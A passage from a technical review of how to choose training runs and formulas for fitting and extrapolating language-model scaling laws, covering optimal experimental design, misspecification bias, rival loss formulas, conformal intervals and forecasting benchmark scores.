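The published details support that explanation for some tasks but not all. Repeating a fit to the same data should give the same result unless the search ends at different parameter values each time. For the learning-rate law above, R² for the fit to all runs averaged −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.66 across repeats. For data mixtures, one law with a standard deviation of 0.58 lowered the average, while the other nine fitted almost perfectly. In these cases, unstable fitting could explain much of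 the difference.

Sparsity is better evidence of misspecification. All four laws gave nearly the same result in every repeat, with an average R² of 0.37, but SL² reached 0.53 with half the total budget.

Li and colleagues also checked whether SL² did well only because it avoided low-compute runs. They fitted each law to the half of the pool that used the least compute, then to the half that used the most. The average R² was 0.32 for the low-compute half and 0.61 for the high-compute half, both below SL²'s average. They concluded that favouring high-compute runs did not fully explain SL²'s performance.

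That is true on average, but the tasks differ:

| Task | Cheap half | Expensive half | All runs | SL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | −0.89 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Repeated data | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Sparsity | −0.67 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Number of experts | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Farseer | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

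In the first three tasks, dropping the lower-compute half of the runs improved the forecast and accounted for most or all of SL²'s advantage over the fit to all the runs. In the last three, it made the forecast worse, probably because the remaining runs covered too narrow a range. Straight-line extrapolation involves the same trade-off between bias and noise.

### What the score leaves out

By Box and Draper's standard, SL²'s score lacks a bias term. Both parts of its uncertainty estimate describe how widely predictions vary when the chosen formula is correct. The between-fit part compares fits of the same formula with different constants, so it can't represent a curve that the formula can't produce with any constants.

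The earlier FineWeb example shows how large the omission can be. Suppose a developer uses SL² to fit a straight line to log loss between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and forecast the loss at 10^24. A straight line has only one best fit, so the between-fit part of the score is zero and the score reduces to V-optimality. If differences in compute between runs are ignored, SL² would place 12 runs with 0.5% noise at the two ends of the range. The calculated uncertainty would be about 0.3%, but the forecast would be 13% too low.

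A more flexible formula would help. If the developer also fitted a floor, the score would include uncertainty about the floor's height, and SL² would choose runs to reduce that uncertainty. But every fit would still assume that one power law continues to the target.

The weights in step 3 can also make the method too confident. They depend on the number of observed runs and each fit's mean squared error on them. With the simplest setting, a fit whose squared error is 10% above the best gets about a quarter of the best fit's weight after 30 runs, and less than 1% after 100. If the formula is wrong, the fit that best matches many low-compute runs may quickly get most of the weight, even if another fit would predict the high-compute runs better.

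Li and colleagues warn that SL² may be unreliable under severe misspecification, especially if the curve changes abruptly beyond the pilot runs and the formula doesn't allow for the change. Their benchmark gives limited evidence about this risk. For the six tasks they took from an earlier collection, they used the ten formulas with the best average results on that collection's leaderboard, and they excluded a task with U-shaped curves because even a fit to all the data was poor.

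Choosing runs according to a wrong formula can also make the problem worse. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) describes how adaptive selection concentrates measurements where the model predicts they will be most informative, so they no longer represent the population of interest. A wrong model fitted to those measurements can then predict worse than it would with its best possible constants. In a scaling ladder, the runs never represent the target region, so adaptive selection can make the fit better or worse for that region. The sparsity results suggest that it sometimes helps.

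Some sequential methods do include bias. In lecture notes, Wiens adds an unknown departure from the fitted formula to the prediction error. The experimenter either plans for the worst case, as Huber did, or estimates the departure from the data as the experiment proceeds. Sinha and Wiens, in *Asymptotics for Robust Sequential Designs in Misspecified Regression Models*, found that researchers could analyse such an experiment with standard methods even in moderately sized samples. *Sequential design augmentation with model misspecification* instead compares the formula with a flexible curve and adds measurements where the variance is high and the formula fits worst. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* addresses a similar concern in tests of web pages and apps.

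A developer could add a bias term to SL²'s score, or consider only runs that keep the worst-case bias below a limit, similar to the approach in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*. The developer could use data to estimate the departure from the assumed scaling law only within the reachable region, and would still have to assume a limit on the departure beyond it.

### Pruning and Bayesian optimisation

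SL² selects which complete runs to carry out. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop training each model. It builds on successive halving, which trains every model a little, drops the least promising, and divides the next share of the budget among the rest. Small models improve fastest at first, so simple halving tends to drop large models too early. The method therefore uses a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts how each loss curve will continue.

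The test used 90 training curves from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With 20 models and a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the surrogate method used 98.7% less compute than training all 20 fully. Simple halving saved the same amount because both methods had the same fixed budget, and its scaling laws were about as accurate. The surrogate method did produce a better final model, with a minimum loss up to 2.84% lower on average.

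*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, September 2026) applies Bayesian optimisation, which uses a surrogate model to choose each new experiment. It searches over hyperparameters as well as model size and data, starting with small compute budgets and raising the limit only slightly at each step. The surrogate then predicts the losses of untrained configurations for use in the final fit.

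On a grid of 909 runs, the method recovered the constants of the full fit with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute that other search procedures needed. With 1% of the grid's compute, its forecasts differed from the full fit's by an average of 1.6% at 10^29 FLOP, six to seven orders of magnitude beyond the data. It did much worse on StepLaw, a dataset with many poor hyperparameter settings.

Jha and colleagues measured that 1.6% against the same formula fitted to the full grid, not against a real model, so the forecast and the full fit would share any bias error. The comparison shows that a developer can reproduce the full fit with less compute, but not that the full fit is right. Schram and colleagues also compared their laws with power laws fitted to more complete data. SL²'s benchmark is more demanding in this respect because it uses the measured losses of larger runs.

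Chen, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search*, study a narrower problem: how the best learning rate or batch size changes with scale. They score each candidate run by dividing the expected reduction in uncertainty about a power law's constants by a power of the compute the run uses. This score resembles D-optimality. They report fitting accurate laws with less than a tenth of the compute that grid search needed, including in tests that trained new models with up to 600 million parameters. They too assume that the power law is correct.

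### Choosing the formula as well as the runs

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption by asking AI agents to choose both the runs and the formula. Eight agent systems each attempted 30 tasks three times, buying recorded results from a priced catalogue. The systems' median R² ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 when they had to buy results, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 when they received all the results for free. The share of attempts that did no better than predicting the average test value, or produced no score, was 32% when agents bought results and 11% when the results were free.

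Agents that acquired the whole catalogue in stages did about as well as agents that were given it outright, so acquiring runs in stages was not itself the problem. Using more compute did not guarantee a better law either. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median result while typically using 4% of the compute required for the whole catalogue. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both typically used about 18%, but their median R² values were 0.56 and 0.24.

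Meng and colleagues also tested simple rules for choosing runs, using one fixed power-law formula. Many tasks contained several groups of runs, such as different model architectures. With 2% of the total compute, choosing the runs that needed the least compute in every group gave a median R² of −1.46. Spreading the same budget across each group's range of compute raised it to about zero. With this formula, a wide range of scales within each group mattered more than covering every group early.

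Even with 10% of the compute needed for all the runs, no rule for choosing runs raised the fixed formula's median R² above 0.09. The figures for SL² are far higher, but the two benchmarks contain different kinds of task. Meng and colleagues kept only tasks on which the fixed formula had an R² of 0.8 or less when fitted to all the data, whereas Li and colleagues mostly used formulas already known to fit well. Neither benchmark tests how SL² performs when its formula is badly wrong.

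In one failed attempt, the choice of runs left an assumption untested. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict image-segmentation error for 22 combinations of architecture and training method. It chose eight runs in each of four low-compute groups and two small runs in each of 14 others. It estimated the shape of the curve from the first four groups, then applied the same exponent everywhere. Its predictions had an R² of −10.8, and the 14 sparsely sampled groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. With a few larger runs in those groups, it could have tested whether the exponent applied there too.

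## Runs that distinguish between rival scaling laws

A run can distinguish between two scaling laws only if they predict different losses for it. Laws that fit the same ladder of runs often give similar predictions at every scale within the developer's budget but different predictions at the target scale. Rival laws may use the same formula with different constants, or different formulas.

The calculations below are original unless attributed to a source.

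### The range of near-optimal fits

A standard fitting program searches from many starting points and returns only the best fit it finds, so it doesn't show which other fits match the runs almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest losses that near-optimal fits predict at a chosen scale. Repeating this at many scales gives a prediction envelope.

They first rewrite each power-law term as Cr^s. Here C is the term's value at the smallest scale on the ladder, r is e^(−α), and s is the natural logarithm of a run's scale divided by the smallest scale. Because s is never negative on the ladder, raising E, C or r never lowers a predicted loss. The search then works as follows:

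1. Take a box of constants, meaning a range of values for each one. The bottom of every range gives the lowest loss that any fit in the box can predict for a run, and the top of every range gives the highest.
2. If a measured loss lies outside those two values, every fit in the box misses it by at least the gap. The gaps for all the runs together give a minimum fitting error for the box.
3. Discard the box if that minimum is too high for a near-optimal fit. Otherwise, split the box in two and check each half.
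4. Work next on whichever box allows the highest prediction at the target. When every fit in that box is near-optimal, within a small extra tolerance, its highest prediction is the top of the envelope. A mirror-image search finds the bottom.

The guarantee covers only constants inside the ranges chosen at the start. Finding each limit took less than a minute for a law with three constants, but the search at tight tolerances required too much computation for the five constants of the Chinchilla form.

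#### A synthetic ladder

For their synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP with 2% noise. The true curve had no floor, and its exponent dropped from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. They fitted a power law with a floor to these losses. Two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12% implied a 74.6-fold difference in compute.

At 300 times the largest training compute, the fits within 1% of the optimum gave losses from 0.120 to 0.239. The true curve gives 0.045, far below that range. Every near-optimal fit represented the change of slope as the approach to a floor, but the true loss kept falling. The range reflects only how much the constants can vary if the formula is right, so even a wide range can exclude the true value.

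A tolerance of 1% is also strict for ten noisy runs. A rough likelihood calculation suggests that a 95% confidence interval would include fits with errors about 20% above the minimum.

#### Four real ladders

The 14- to 146-fold differences in predicted compute came from the Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi runs and a set of 149 runs from Apple. For these runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei accepted every fit at least as good as the standard procedure's. That procedure's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum, so they accepted some fits that a better search would have excluded. On the Llama 3 runs, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125. But they used a local search to find the extreme fits, and it may have missed more extreme ones.

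The disagreement also looks larger as a ratio of compute than as a difference in loss. On the FineWeb curve, increasing compute 14-fold from 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by 3.5%, and a 146-fold increase lowers it by 5.4%. Those differences are still many times the error of the best published forecasts.

### Four formulas and their errors

The Chinchilla form adds separate terms for size and data, so it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Its main rivals drop that assumption or allow the slope to change:

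- **Skaling** raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k, and becomes the Chinchilla form when k is 1. When k is below 1, increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate reductions added up.
- **Farseer** lets the floor, the size of the data term and the data exponent all vary with N. It has nine constants.
- **A broken power law** with one break is L = a + bx^(−c₀)[1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^(1/|f|)]^(−f), where x is a measure of scale. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor a has slope −c₀ before the break. The slope afterwards is −(c₀ + c₁) if f is positive and −(c₀ − c₁) if it is negative. A small |f| makes the change sharp.

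*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several variables and reports more accurate extrapolations than with other formulas. It also shows that the sum of two power laws is a broken power law with f = −1. A constant floor is a power law with exponent zero, so a power law plus a floor is the special case in which the slope after the break is zero. This is why the synthetic ladder could not separate a floor from a change of slope.

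Videau and colleagues, who proposed Skaling, compared three of these formulas on two sets of runs, the Farseer runs and their own set, SK-Grid. They fitted each formula to a full grid of sizes and token counts, then to an L-shaped subset of the smallest models at many token counts and the shortest runs at many sizes. The table gives the average percentage error on runs with both larger models and more data than the grid. There are seven such runs in the Farseer set and three in SK-Grid.

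| Formula | Farseer runs, full grid | Farseer runs, L-shape | SK-Grid, full grid | SK-Grid, L-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.46 | 9.82 | 5.17 | 14.63 |
| Farseer | 2.43 | 2.37 | 3.98 | 4.64 |
| Skaling | 2.31 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

The L-shape used about a tenth of the full grid's compute on the Farseer runs and a fifth on SK-Grid. The choice of formula mattered much more with the L-shape, because it leaves out the runs where model size and data are both large. With the full Farseer grid, the three formulas were almost equally accurate on the largest runs.

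Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested a different selection. Their own formula is L = E + (L₀ − E)h/(1 + h), where L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and h is the sum of terms for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. They held out the 10% of runs with the most compute. These are the typical errors, as root mean squares in per cent, on runs from four published studies:

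| Formula | Chinchilla | Farseer | Gadre and colleagues | Porian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| Farseer | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Broken power law, two breaks | 6.7 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Bryant-Liu | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

The broken power law did badly partly because Bryant and Liu followed the usual practice of combining size, data and compute into a single variable, which forces runs with very different ratios of tokens to parameters onto one curve. The result is weak evidence about Caballero and colleagues' version with several variables.

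The two studies also reached different results for Farseer's formula. Videau and colleagues found that its error on the seven largest Farseer runs varied widely between fits, with a standard deviation of 1.93 percentage points. Bryant and Liu reproduced the formula's good published results on runs of this kind. A formula with nine constants is hard to fit, so the fitting program may matter as much as the formula.

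In both studies the researchers' own formula performed best, and neither study compared Skaling with the Bryant-Liu formula. The tests also extrapolated only short distances. The seven large Farseer runs used only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the fitted grid, and the three large SK-Grid runs used about ten times as much. The formula that predicts best over such distances may not do so at 300 times the compute.

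### T-optimality

In 1975 the statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a criterion for choosing runs that tell two formulas apart. The experimenter assumes that one formula, f, is true and that its constants are known. The rival formula, g, may choose whatever constants bring it closest to f at the design's settings. The criterion is the squared disagreement that remains:

T = minimum over g's constants of Σ pᵢ[f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)]²,

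where pᵢ is the share of runs at setting xᵢ. The T-optimal design makes T as large as possible. With n runs, nT/σ² is the evidence against the rival, measured as the extra residual sum of squares in units of the noise variance. At the best design, the refitted rival misses f by the same amount at every chosen setting and by no more anywhere else.

When the true scaling law is a parabola and the rival is a straight line, the T-optimal design puts a quarter of the runs at each end of the range and half in the middle. This design maximizes the signal of lack of fit that Box and Draper require a design to reveal. For the ladder from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP with 12 runs, the expected residual sum of squares is about 470σ², compared with 115σ² for the three equal groups they would accept. However, the T-optimal design uses nearly three times the compute, and its spread raises the average squared bias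 of the fitted line by 31%.

Nobody knows the true constants in advance, so experimenters usually choose one run at a time. They fit both formulas to the results so far, make the next run where the two fits disagree most, and refit.

#### Choosing the next run

Suppose a developer has one run at 10^18 FLOP and one at 10^22, each with 0.5% noise, and wants to forecast the loss at 10^24. The forecast could use either a straight line through log loss or the FineWeb law with its floor, using constants from an earlier ladder. A simple score for each possible run is the squared difference between the two formulas' predictions for that run, divided by the compute it takes.

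The last column of the table instead shows the worst-case error at 10^24, from noise and bias together, if the developer draws a line through the new run and the one at 10^22. The true curve can have any shape as long as its curvature never exceeds the FineWeb value of β = 0.0625.

| Next run (FLOP) | Disagreement | Squared disagreement (%²) per 10^20 FLOP | Worst-case error at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
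| 10^18.5 | 3.0% | 277 | 17% |
| 10^19 | 4.9% | 245 | 16% |
| 10^20 | 6.2% | 39 | 13% |
| 10^21 | 4.4% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 10^21.5 | 2.5% | 0.2 | 8% |

The disagreement score is highest for a run of 10^18.5 FLOP, with 10^19 close behind. The best run by the worst-case criterion is 10^21.5 FLOP, a thousand times larger. Part of this gap arises because the disagreement score is adjusted for compute and the worst-case criterion is not. If the fall in worst-case squared error were divided by compute, the smallest run would also be best by that criterion. Without the adjustment, disagreement is largest at 10^20, in the middle of the range, but worst-case error is still lowest near the top.

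The two criteria suit different decisions. If the FineWeb law is right, a run at 10^19 will fall 4.9% below the line, nearly eight standard errors. The developer can then abandon the line and fit a law with a floor to the three runs, which gives a forecast with a noise error of about 1.2% and no bias. A developer who follows the worst-case criterion keeps the line and accepts an error of up to 8%. That limit holds for every curve within the curvature bound, including curves that neither formula can describe, whereas the 1.2% figure holds only if the law with a floor is true.

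#### Rivals that agree along the ladder

A parabola in log compute is much harder to reject than a straight line. If the parabola passes through the FineWeb curve at 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, the two differ by at most about 0.3% between those points, but by nearly 5% at 10^24. With 0.5% noise, separating them by two standard errors inside the range would take about 20 runs at each of four budgets, including 10^22. With 0.1% noise, one run at each budget would be enough. Controlling the recipe carefully to reduce noise can therefore help more in telling the formulas apart than choosing where to place the runs.

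For formulas in both size and data, four runs can test the Chinchilla form's main assumption without fitting any constants. The developer trains a small and a large model, each on a small and a large number of tokens, and calculates

loss(small, few) − loss(small, many) − loss(large, few) + loss(large, many).

This is exactly zero for any law that adds a function of size to a function of data. Suppose instead that Skaling is true with k = 0.5, α = 0.32 and β = 0.39, and that the smallest run has equal size and data terms and a loss 1.5 above a floor of 1.84. If the large settings are 16 times the small ones, the result is −0.07. With 0.5% noise, that is a little over two standard errors, so the developer would need a few repeats or a wider square.

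Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla form was accurate in the middle of the grid, but its errors grew to several per cent at the corners, with opposite signs at neighbouring corners. The most informative run to add to an L-shaped ladder is therefore a large model trained on many tokens. The L-shape saves compute by leaving out that corner, so a developer who uses it should reserve some compute for one such run.

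If both formulas are wrong, one will still fit the T-optimal runs better, and it may extrapolate worse than the other. The choice of runs also depends on which formula the experimenter assumes to be true. A developer with several candidate formulas could avoid that assumption by computing SL²'s between-fit term across fits of all of them instead of fits of only one.

### Why Delphi's forecast held

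The Delphi ladder is the strongest evidence that a developer does not always need to settle these questions. Its forecast, based on 81 runs at seven budgets between 3.3 × 10^18 and 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, came within 0.2% at 10^23 FLOP. In orders of magnitude, the extrapolation was longer than the range the runs covered.

Several features of the ladder probably helped, because they reduce noise and remove errors that vary with scale. Marin used one architecture, one data mixture and a fixed rule for adjusting the learning rate to the number of training tokens. Warm-up took 10% of every run, which avoids the bias that a fixed-length warm-up causes in small runs. The team also ran 3,737 hyperparameter trials, which Li and Liu (2026) describe in *Meta Models* as a search over seven optimiser settings at 24 combinations of width, batch size and token budget.

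The runs formed equal-compute curves, with about 12 runs at each compute budget, so the team could estimate the lowest achievable loss for that budget. The large models also followed the compute-optimal recipe. The team therefore only had to extrapolate the lowest loss to larger budgets, not predict loss at unusual ratios of tokens to parameters.

The accuracy of the Delphi forecast depended on the team's choice of extrapolation as well as on the runs. Li and Liu compared predictions for seven larger Delphi runs between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP. The team's forecast had an average error of 0.0182 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), while a fit of the Chinchilla form had an error of 0.149, about eight times as large. An error of 0.0182 is about 0.7% of a loss of 2.5, so the 0.2% error for the largest run was better than the ladder's typical result. Delphi is also one of the four ladders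 on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found at least a 14-fold range in predicted compute, so its runs allowed many extrapolations.

Registering the forecast in advance prevents researchers from choosing the formula after seeing the answer. But one accurate forecast can't show how often the method would succeed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) refitted a scaling law to Delphi's ten compute budgets to predict how well models compress worked solutions to maths problems. The law became inaccurate once enough of the larger models were held out of the fit.

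A later Marin forecast has been less accurate so far. It extrapolates from four smaller runs to a mixture-of-experts model with about 535 billion parameters. By 24 September 2026, with 14.6% of training complete, its average error over 14 checkpoints was 0.0576 nats. Li and Liu's forecast, which used a general-purpose prediction model for tables of data, had an error of 0.0216, but they had also given that model the losses from the first 3.8% of the large run. Without those early losses, its error was 0.0788, worse than Marin's. These errors are from partway through training, so they don't yet show which forecast of the final loss is better.

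The start of the target run can therefore be a useful evaluation run, because it is the only one at the target's model size. On the seven larger Delphi runs, adding the first 20% of each run reduced the average error in predicting the rest of that run by 56%, but the prediction improved for only four of them.

### Conformal prediction intervals

An envelope allows for different constants, and a set of rival formulas allows for a few different shapes. Conformal prediction instead builds an interval from the errors a formula has already made, without assuming that the formula is right. In its simplest form, the developer:

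1. fits the formula to some of the runs;
2. measures its errors on n other runs, called the calibration runs;
3. sorts the absolute errors and takes the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, for a 90% interval;
4. adds and subtracts that error from each new prediction.

If the new run is exchangeable with the n calibration runs, meaning that any order of the n + 1 errors is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it falls within the interval at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any noise distribution, even if the formula is badly wrong, but it requires at least nine calibration runs.

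*Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) applies conformal prediction to forecasts beyond the largest run. On synthetic data resembling the Pythia models, its 90% intervals covered 89.7% of the held-out results, while standard 95% intervals from least squares covered only 61.3%. The coverage guarantee, which the paper describes as distribution-free, makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. But it does require larger runs to be exchangeable with smaller ones, and they are not if the formula's error grows with scale. The synthetic results show only that the error did not grow too much in that simulation.

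The guarantee fails, for example, for the pure power law fitted to the FineWeb curve between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP. Calibration runs in that range would differ from the law mainly because of noise. With 0.5% noise the interval would be about ±1%, but the law's prediction at 10^22 FLOP was 8.5% too low.

Bryant and Liu recognise the problem and calibrate on extrapolations instead. They sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the lowest 40%, and record its errors on the remaining runs. They repeat this, raising the cut-off in steps of 5% until it passes 85%, and build the interval from all the errors. Positive and negative errors set separate limits, so the interval can correct for a formula that always predicts too low. The errors are not independent, since successive fits share most of their runs, but they reflect the misspecification that worries the developer.

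Even these intervals are reliable only over extrapolation distances similar to those in the calibration. An example uses noise-free FineWeb losses at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Measured in log loss, a straight line fitted to the log losses of the first three runs is 5.6% too low at 10^21 FLOP and 13.1% too low at 10^22, and a line fitted to the first four is 7.5% too low at 10^22. Three errors are too few for a formal 90% interval, but their full range gives an informal one for a line fitted to all five runs.

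| Target (FLOP) | Line's prediction | Interval from earlier errors | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.85 | 1.95 to 2.11 | 2.03 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.75 to 1.89 | 1.96 |

At 10^23, one order of magnitude beyond the data, the interval corrects the line's bias and contains the true loss. At 10^24, the interval lies entirely below the true loss, and the line's error is 16.8%, larger than any error in the calibration.

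Giving more weight to the largest calibration runs would not restore the guarantee, because none of them is at the target's scale. To restore it, the developer would have to assume how errors grow with distance from the calibration runs, which is the same kind of assumption as Huber's limit on a derivative.

The guarantee could still hold if the developer calibrated on whole projects instead of single runs. Each earlier project would contribute one error, the difference between its large model's loss and the loss forecast from its ladder, at a similar extrapolation distance. Nine such errors would be enough for a 90% interval if the new project were exchangeable with the old ones. Delphi provides one error, at about 300 times the fitted compute.

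## Forecasting benchmark scores and capabilities

Developers care about loss mainly as a guide to what a model can do. They measure abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and report the share that the model gets right. Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. Loss falls a little with every increase in scale, so even the smallest run on a ladder gives some information about the curve. A benchmark score can stay at its floor across the whole ladder, then rise steeply at larger scales and level off near its ceiling.

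The calculations below are original unless attributed to a source.

### Floors, ceilings and a finite number of questions

A common formula for such a score is the logistic curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where p is the probability of a correct answer and x is log₁₀C. The midpoint m is the scale at which the model answers half the questions correctly, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Rearranging gives ln[p/(1 − p)] = k(x − m), so the logarithm of the odds is a straight line in log compute. Guessing complicates this. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores 25%.

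Scores are also noisy because a test has a limited number of questions. For n questions of equal difficulty, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the expected score. At a score of 50%, this is 2.2 percentage points for OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and 0.4 points for MMLU, which covers academic subjects and has 14,042. The noise is somewhat lower when the forecast is for the same fixed set of questions, since every model is tested on the same easy and hard ones. Training adds further variation. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores of models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their random seed could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks.

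### Information from runs below the rise

If the steepness k is known, the information that one tested model gives about the midpoint is nk²p(1 − p), and its inverse is the approximate variance of the estimated midpoint. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a model that scores 50% and 0.0196 for one that scores 2%, so the developer would need about 13 times as many questions to get the same information from the weaker model.

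Guessing makes weak models much less informative. On four-option questions, a model that can solve 2% and guesses the rest scores 26.5%. Testing it gives 1/135 as much information as testing a model that can solve half the questions.

When k is also unknown, the best two-point design for estimating both constants tests one model that scores 18% and another that scores 82%. Box and Draper could specify positions in advance as fractions of the target region, but here the best positions depend on scores that the developer learns only after training the models.

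Suppose that the logistic curve is exactly right, with k = 2 and a midpoint at 10^24 FLOP, and that the test has 1,000 questions and no guessing. The developer trains two models and extends a straight line through their log-odds.

| Runs at (FLOP) | True scores | Forecast for 10^24, one standard error either side |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 and 10^22 | 0.25% and 1.8% | 19% to 81% |
| 10^22 and 10^23 | 1.8% and 12% | 42% to 58% |

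The first range is almost useless even though the formula is correct, because the smaller model gets only two or three questions right and the extrapolation weights of −2 and 3 multiply the noise.

The choice of formula adds a much larger uncertainty. The curve −ln p = A/C^α also has a floor and a ceiling, and with suitable constants it passes exactly through the scores at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. It predicts 17% at 10^24 instead of 50%, and reaches 50% only at about 240 times that compute. More questions at the two original scales can't show which curve is right, because both predict the same scores there. A run at 10^23 FLOP could, since the original curve predicts 12% there and this one predicts 7%.

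Runs that all sit below the rise can't be used to predict when it will come without some such assumption, wherever they are placed, for the same reason that a ladder can't rule out a later bend in the loss curve. The formula in *Hinted Scaling Laws* holds the score at a constant floor until an S-shaped curve overtakes it. Moving the curve's midpoint doesn't change the predictions for models still at the floor, so those models provide no information about the midpoint.

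The developer can instead look for something that changes before the score does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) does this within individual training runs. It uses an earlier change inside a language model to forecast when the model will form induction heads, parts of the network that continue repeated patterns. The researchers also prevented the ability from appearing in some runs to measure false alarms. Using a precursor still requires assuming that the ability will follow it in the large model as it did in the small ones.

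### Finer measures of the same ability

All-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 0.7 per token the score is 2.8%, and at 0.9 it is 35%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly because researchers chose measures like this.

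Developers can instead measure the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which varies even when the model never produces that answer. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether this helps developers choose training data. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and checked how often small models predicted which of two datasets would give the better large model. On two code benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for predicting the better dataset, but their probabilities for the correct answer predicted it about 80% of the time.

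The same change did not help on two maths benchmarks. Probabilities also lost their advantage as the small models approached the target's compute, and accuracy tended to predict better within the last order of magnitude. A model answers incorrectly whenever it assigns a higher probability to a wrong option than to the right one, so a rising probability for the right answer does not guarantee a rising score.

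Some abilities appear abruptly even on measures finer than accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the model's probabilities all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used different random seeds to train models on addition, and their results formed separate clusters even on a continuous measure. A developer with only one training run per model size could not see such a split, and averaging over seeds might give a score that hardly any of the models actually get.

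### Making the test easier

A developer who can't afford larger models can still move small ones towards the informative middle of the curve by giving them help. *Hinted Scaling Laws* tests three ways of doing this:

- showing the model the first part of a worked solution;
- showing the whole solution with some words hidden;
- combining the model's next-token scores with those of a stronger model, which acts as a teacher.

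The researchers measured each model at several levels of help and fitted one S-shaped law for score as a function of both compute and help. They used it to predict the score of a larger model with no help.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Delphi models' unaided scores stay at the noise floor until about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scores above 7%. Using the teacher method and models of at most 10^20 FLOP, the researchers forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

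Repeating runs also reduced the teacher method's error. Averaged over nine choices of fitted models, the error was 3.3 points when most budgets had extra random seeds and 10.2 points with only the original seed. Here, noise amplified by a long extrapolation caused more error than the simple formula did.

The method also did well on released model families, although the main comparison left out family-benchmark pairs in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. Across all the families and benchmarks in the study, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary S-curves.

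Extrapolating with hints still requires an assumption about shape. Under the law, a given increase in help is equivalent to the same increase in log compute at every score above the floor. The developer wants to predict the score of a large model without help, but the runs cover only small models, with and without help. The design therefore leaves out the corner of interest, as the L-shaped ladders in the previous section do.

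### Forecasts through loss

A two-step forecast predicts loss from scale and then the score from loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to forecast the scores of two OLMo models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on about 5 trillion. It fits the forecast to 16 smaller runs, with four model sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four token counts for each size. Together, these runs used less than 1% of the two larger models' combined training compute.

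For each benchmark they:

1. fitted the Chinchilla form to the loss on the correct answers, measured per byte of text;
2. fitted an S-curve that converts this loss into a score;
3. put the forecast loss for the large model into the S-curve.

The second step had far more data than the first because every checkpoint supplies a pair of loss and score, giving about 1,400 pairs. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) makes the same point and therefore concentrates on choosing runs for the loss forecast. Checkpoints suit the second step better than the first, as long as models with equal loss get equal scores.

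However, the checkpoints don't reach the target's loss, so the S-curve is extrapolated too. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial point that assumes the curve reaches a perfect score at zero loss, partly because the small models' scores on some tasks were too low to determine the curve.

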